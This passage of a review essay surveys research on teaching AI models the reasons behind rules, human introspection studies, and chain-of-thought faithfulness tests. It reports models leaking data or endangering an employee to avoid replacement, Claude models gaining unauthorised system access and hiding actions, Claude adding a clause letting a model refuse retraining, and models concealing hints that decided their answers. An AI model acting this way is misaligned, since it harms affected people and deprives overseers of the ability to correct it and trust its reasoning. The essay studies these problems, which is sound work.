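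Changing the text a model reads early in training seems to help outside Anthropic too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that this kind of change substantially improved measures of misalignment, even after later training. It suggests that a model that starts close to the intended values may be less likely to pick up a wrong goal early and then hide it.

### The same cheeses for different reasons

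*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that reasons can determine what a model learns from examples. The researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but they used open models, which makes the work easier for outsiders to check. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on invented documents about a specification and the reasons behind it. The model is then fine-tuned on demonstrations.

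In their main illustration, the demonstrations express preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or because they favour American ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a specification for each explanation, gave one to each of two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, and then trained both copies on the same cheese data. The copy given the affordability specification then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Giving a copy its specification without the cheese data had a weaker effect.

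As with the stamped X-rays, a statement of the reason settled what more data of the same kind could not.

The researchers then tried the method on a more serious problem, self-preservation. They wrote a specification that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations. In the test, the model worked as an email agent and found out that it might be replaced. It could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

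| Training | Misalignment, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with chains of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row imitates the first stage of deliberative alignment but leaves out reinforcement learning, so it isn't a fair test of OpenAI's full method. The documents' advantage also depended on the amount of data. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included chains of thought, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents.

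The documents reduced the number of demonstrations needed for the same result by a factor of 10 to 60. However, this comparison excludes the 41 million tokens in the documents. If each demonstration had 500 tokens, 80,000 of them would total 40 million tokens, so the total amount of text might hardly change. The saving still matters if demonstrations are scarce, as they would be if people had to write them.

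Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested whether explaining a rule works better than adding detail to it. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided the rules into many subrules. The amount of training data was the same for all three. Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment. The explanations were better at preventing one fault in particular, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action:

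| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

This comparison is better than most because it tests reasons against an equal amount of other guidance. The result supports explaining rules, but also shows that a longer list of rules is a reasonable substitute for some purposes.

### What 164 examples can undo

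Working outside the leading laboratories, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on models with up to 110 billion parameters in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that requires them to share work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions cost. Another described clerks who maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. The researchers trained each model on about 190 million tokens from one of the two sets, then on 8,192 demonstrations.

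When both motives led to the same choice in every demonstration, the documents determined what the models learned, as in the cheese experiment. The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The table gives the results for the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on new cases where fairness and profit conflict.

| Motive in the documents | Followed it, all demonstrations ambiguous | Followed it, 2% contradict it |
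|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

Two percent of the demonstrations, totaling less than 100,000 tokens, thus outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The demonstrations gave the documents no support, because the other 98% fit both motives and every demonstration that distinguished the motives contradicted the documents.

This is still a serious problem for developers, because their training data will contain some demonstrations that reward the wrong motive. The documents had less influence even when a tenth of the demonstrations favoured the charter, a tenth favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. The damage was also hard to notice, because in ordinary conversation the answers of the model that had switched to profit showed about as much knowledge of the charter, and support for it, as those of the model that still followed it.

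The effect also depended on the kind of training. With Gemma-4-26B, the charter documents raised the share of charter-following choices by 34% over a control model when the model imitated ambiguous demonstrations, but by only 8% when it learned from rewards without a chain of thought. Models that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheaper crew.

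Kutasov and colleagues had found the opposite, that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. This is probably because they rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if the rewards encourage cheating.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers can't demonstrate every behavior they want, and principles are attractive mainly because they might cover the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this by demonstrating five of the charter's seven clauses and covering the other two only in the documents. The documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma-3-27B. The gains were smaller when the documents only described the two clauses, without examples of clerks applying them.

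In a second setting, which used an invented version of the programming language Python, the models did worse on rules that weren't demonstrated the longer they trained on demonstrations of other rules.

These experiments may underestimate the value of reasons, because the rules are largely arbitrary. The charter settles some ties by a crew's registry number, and the invented Python requires two semicolons at the end of every line. A model can't work out either rule from a principle, so it has to remember them, whereas a model that understands why blackmail is wrong could in theory recognise a kind of coercion it has never read about. Most of the results also come from a single training run per condition.

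Other studies that Baines and colleagues discuss had mixed results. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear during later training on reasoning, and they saw no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but the benefits were weaker when the model had to resist pressure.

### Evidence from released models

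Anthropic applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, and that paper says the result was "a far safer model". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a later assessment from inside the company, is much less positive. It says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

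Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several such incidents. In cybersecurity tests that summer, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems or took other unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards, and Anthropic partly blames poor operational security. But it also blames the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. These faults are very close to the ones the advice dataset was supposed to correct.

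Lindsey gives an overall judgement, not an experimental result. It is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, because training on reasons can generalise better than training on decisions and still not generalise well enough. The incidents don't show that teaching reasons failed, since nobody knows what the same models would have done without it. But they are a strong reason not to treat a rate of 1% on three fictional dilemmas as a measure of how a model will behave elsewhere. The pessimistic assessment is somewhat more credible because it comes from the company that developed the method.

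### From written principles to human feature labels

None of these experiments measured people giving feedback case by case. People wrote the constitution and the safety policies, and language models turned them into training data. The advice dataset's three million tokens are roughly 2.25 million words, which would take a person writing 500 words an hour about 4,500 hours. The studies don't report how long the people involved spent. They suggest that a few pages of human reasons can have a large effect once a model expands them, but they can't show whether an annotator should spend the next hour on reasons or on output labels.

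The expansion can also spread a mistaken reason from the source to every document. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026), Lundqvist describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help create documents that would teach a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause allowing a model to refuse to carry out changes it finds abhorrent. The trained model never agreed to objectionable retraining, however many documents it was trained on, although the method worked for other unusual beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and the belief may just have been harder to teach than the others.

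The experiments with opposing motives can also be read as tests of a completely wrong reason. If the developers of the cheese model had wanted it to value affordability but had written the pro-American specification by mistake, the model would have learned the wrong value. The fictional clerks likewise adopted either motive about equally well when the demonstrations were ambiguous. But 164 demonstrations halved the influence of the profit documents. A fairly small number of output labels can therefore correct a wrong reason, if they cover cases where the right and wrong reasons lead to different decisions.

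None of these studies tested scattered errors by making a known share of the reasons wrong and measuring how performance changed. The closest experiment is the one where Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final rewrite, which lowered the quality of all the advice at once. If 10% of the documents, chosen at random, gave a bad reason, the other 90% might well outweigh them, as they would with output labels, but this is a guess.

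Baines and colleagues cite work by Mayne and colleagues in which models learned imperfectly from documents that contained negations. Many feature labels are negative, such as "the stamp should not count". A developer teaching such a label through documents may do better to describe what the model should look at instead and include examples of a model doing so.

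## Tests of whether stated reasons are the real ones

When an annotator explains why one chatbot answer is better, training usually assumes that the explanation is true. Grading the steps in a chain of thought is useful only if the model's answer depends on those steps. Researchers test both assumptions by changing something that affects a choice, without drawing attention to it, and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

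### Stockings and word pairs

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. The right-most item was also the favourite when 378 people chose among four different nightgowns.

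In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name something, such as a detergent. Memorising "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs and gave other reasons, such as Tide being the best-known detergent. About half of those who gave the expected word may have been right about their reasons, since 10% of students would have given it without any cue.

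Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what causes such choices. They thought these explanations were correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't. If they are right, an annotator will probably mention accuracy as a reason for preferring a chatbot's answer, but not bold type or the order of the answers. However, they admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general.

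The main criticism is that the shoppers may have reported their reasons correctly. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), point out that people looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new one if it seems no worse. With identical stockings, this rule always leads to the right-most pair, even though the shopper compares only quality. Position affects only the order of the comparisons. In the same way, someone who views flats all week and picks the one she saw on Thursday isn't unconsciously influenced by the day. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that the experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision process, not whether they can observe the process itself.

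This is a good defence of the shoppers, but it doesn't make their reasons useful for training. A reward model trained on their choices and the reason "better quality" would be trained to detect a difference in quality that did not exist.

### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they never made. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

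Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who voiced suspicions afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices. Some explanations of swapped faces mentioned features that only the rejected face had, while others clearly described the face originally chosen. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. A computerised version in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a similar detection rate of 16.9%.

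Perhaps people notice the swap but don't mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out, but Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found strong evidence that they do. They swapped eight pictures per person on a computer, and later asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs.

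| Experiment | Swaps reported at the time | Unreported swaps identified afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 13% | – |
| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 56% | 83% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 60% | 29% |

Participants' pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at the pictures they had chosen, including when they reported nothing, which suggests surprise.

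The criticism is convincing for colour photographs but less so for faces, which the original experiment used. The 29% may be too low, because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Participants later identified only 53% of the swapped faces they had pointed out themselves, so it is still unclear how many of Johansson's participants noticed the trick.

Whether participants noticed the swaps may not matter much for feedback on reasons. Ten of the participants who saw colour photographs never reported a swap during the experiment, but all ten later said they had noticed. Nine of them thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. So people who have to give a reason may make one up even when they know the choice wasn't theirs. An annotation form that requires an explanation for every label could also lead annotators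 to make up reasons.

### Reporting the weight of each feature

People are much better at reporting their real reasons when they can see the possible reasons in a list. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or plot. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights for each person.

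The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. To check whether participants were just inferring their weights from their own choices, the researchers showed those choices to other people and paid them to guess the weights accurately. The observers' guesses had average correlations of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the participants probably knew something about their decisions that the choices didn't reveal.

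About half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without those participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. But individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured predicted who would be accurate. A developer therefore couldn't easily select annotators who know their own reasons.

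Farber (2026), a student thesis, found that people knew much less about their reasons for choosing food. Only 12.9% of 471 people gave their top ranking to the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing among nine attributes. However, each person made only 27 choices, which is few for estimating nine weights, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates.

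### What did count and what ought to count

All these experiments ask people what influenced a choice they had already made. A feature label instead states what ought to influence the answer, and people can be right about that even when they are wrong about what influenced them. For example, a radiologist can know that a hospital's stamp on an X-ray isn't a sign of disease without knowing how she reads the X-ray. The shoppers who denied that position had affected them would presumably also have said that it shouldn't, and that instruction would improve a reward model trained on their choices.

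Researchers can check such statements without relying on introspection, as they did by comparing volunteers' feature labels with an oracle's. The same is true of many rationales. For example, the word "underwhelming" is evidence that a film review is negative even if the annotator had already decided it was negative before reading that word.

Stated reasons for preferences are harder to test, because the person's other choices may be the only thing to check them against. The method of Peng and colleagues depends especially heavily on introspection, because it also learns from the features people don't mention, and people can't mention an influence they didn't notice. It is probably safer to ask annotators "should length count?" than "did length affect your choice?"

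### Annotators who agree on the answer

Even if annotators reported their reasons perfectly, those reasons might differ. The labellers of physics solutions, for example, often agreed that a solution contained an error but disagreed about where it was.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that such differences between annotators are partly stable. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each judgement. Their labels agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.31 to 0.41 between pairs). The researchers then trained a classifier to identify which annotator had written an explanation. Given one label and its explanation, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 such pairs from the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

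Some of this comes from habits that don't matter for training. A classifier that used only surface features of the explanations, such as length and quotation marks, reached 50.2% on single explanations. The main classifier could also see the labels, and the annotators favoured different ones. But the explanations seem to differ even when the labels match. Chen and colleagues trained language models to imitate one annotator by contrasting that person's explanations with those of others who had chosen the same label, and this made the imitations more recognisable. The experiment doesn't measure how often two people who choose the same label cite the same evidence.

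Stable differences are a problem if one of the habits is wrong. The researchers describe two annotators who both notice that the sentences share many words. One takes this as proof that the second sentence follows from the first, while the other doesn't think it is enough. Shared words are the spurious feature that Katakkar and colleagues found in marked evidence for this task. More explanations from the first annotator wouldn't correct the mistake, but using several annotators would help if they don't all have the same habit.

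### Adding a hint

A model's stated reasons are faithful if its answer really depends on them. The most common test uses multiple-choice questions. Researchers record the model's answer, ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, and look for cases where the answer switches to that option. They then calculate

admission rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers.

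If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, including a Stanford professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer, and an answer key that somebody accessed without permission. A more explicitly worded hint may change more answers and also be mentioned more often, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

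*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three commercial models on medical questions with wrong hints:

| Model | Switched to the hinted answer | Drop in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 77% | 69 points | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 72% | 65 points | almost never |
| Gemini | 82% | 74 points | almost never |

A doctor reading explanations from ChatGPT or Gemini would usually have seen no sign that a hint had decided the answer. Models trained to reason at length don't necessarily do better. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning relied on a hint, their explanations disclosed it less than 20% of the time, but also notes that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others.

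The argument about the stockings applies here too. If the model can write equally persuasive arguments for whichever option the hint names, the hint determines the answer, even if it did so by leading the model to write arguments for option B that were the immediate cause of the answer. A grader who approved those arguments would be rewarding reasoning that could just as easily have supported another option.

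*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning that occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. Some leading models answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Each answer may come with a sensible explanation, but at least one explanation must be wrong.

Models also differ in how visible their reasons are when they depart from their instructions. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to stay faithful to source documents, including some whose claims they tended to reject. In 65.1% of its chains of thought on such documents, Claude argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o mostly departed from the source without mentioning in its reasoning that it was doing so, while DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful to the documents. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* describes Claude's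 pattern as dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible to anyone who hasn't seen the instructions. But a grader who has seen them can correct Claude's pattern more easily than GPT-4o's, because Claude's reasoning includes the reason for the departure.

### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts a step as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite doesn't affect the answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes two kinds of change. Another model either rewords the reasoning, which shouldn't affect the answer, or adds a plausible but wrong next step.

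An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may not have used its stated reasoning at all, or it may have corrected the wrong step. A chain can also contain the same information more than once. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step often revealed little because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. For example, if a solution calculates 15% of 80 in two ways, removing either calculation makes no difference, even though the answer may depend on having at least one of them.

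A model's reasoning can affect its answer without the model acknowledging it later. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting text into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. For a question where Einstein was an expected answer, the inserted text might be an instruction to avoid him because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. Such text influenced the answers, but the models didn't disclose this. Developers who want to give feedback on reasons should therefore prefer the original chain of thought to an explanation the model writes afterwards.

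*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a more direct test in which researchers change the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning. If a model's stated reason for recommending a flat is that it is close to a station, researchers can change the prompt to put the station across town and see whether the recommendation changes. This comes closest to testing a feature label, since it shows whether the named feature affects the output.

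*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model on one such test may not make its reasons more faithful by other measures. For example, a model could learn to mention every hint and still write reasoning steps that its answer doesn't depend on.

### When the stated reasoning matters

Chains of thought are more reliable on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. On other questions, the model may settle on an answer early and continue to write reasoning that no longer affects it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also links the role of the reasoning to task difficulty. Feedback on steps is therefore most likely to affect the real reasoning on hard problems, but people also find it hardest to agree on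 which step is wrong in those problems.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models' answers were less faithful to their reasoning when the models were less certain of them, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. Faithfulness was not consistently linked to whether the answer was right. Checking final answers is therefore not a good way to select faithful reasoning for training, but discarding answers the model is unsure about might help.

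Penalising a model for the content of its chain of thought can make the chain less informative without changing the model's behaviour. Incorrect rewards can have a similar effect, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that training can also make reasoning more useful to people who monitor it. Developers should therefore decide, before giving feedback on reasoning steps, whether they also need the chain of thought to monitor the model. If they do, they should test after training whether it still serves that purpose.

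### Reasoning that people cannot read

Future models may not reason in ordinary language. They could pass lists of numbers from one step to the next, or write in a shorthand that people can't understand. People could then no longer mark individual steps or correct the reasoning in words, as the experts did for medical literature reviews.

If a model's reasoning were unreadable, people could still give other kinds of feedback on reasons. A radiologist could label the stamp as irrelevant, and developers could write documents explaining the reasons for a rule, because the model could still learn from readable text. The hint test could show that a hint had changed the answer, but not whether the model's reasoning mentioned that influence.

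Developers would have to rely more on features inside the model. This might be difficult, because *Would this change your answer?* tested interpretability tools on Qwen3-8B and found that they did not improve on reading the transcript. The tools might be more useful where there is no readable transcript, but their results would also be harder to check.

Deliberative alignment is a borderline case. In an online discussion with williawa, one participant argues that it appeals largely because developers can shape how a model reasons about a policy, which would be hard if nobody could read the reasoning. The other replies that both stages can work without anyone reading it, and that filtering the reasoning only makes the result more robust. In the second participant's experiments, the models mentioned the relevant parts of the policy 80% to 90% of the time without filtering. In longer conversations,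 this might drop to 50% without filtering, compared with 90% with it.

These informal estimates suggest that unreadable reasoning would weaken the method but not make it impossible. However, the estimates themselves come from reading the models' reasoning. If developers couldn't read it, they could still run the same training, but they would have to judge from the model's answers whether it recalled the policy in half of the relevant cases or in nearly all of them.
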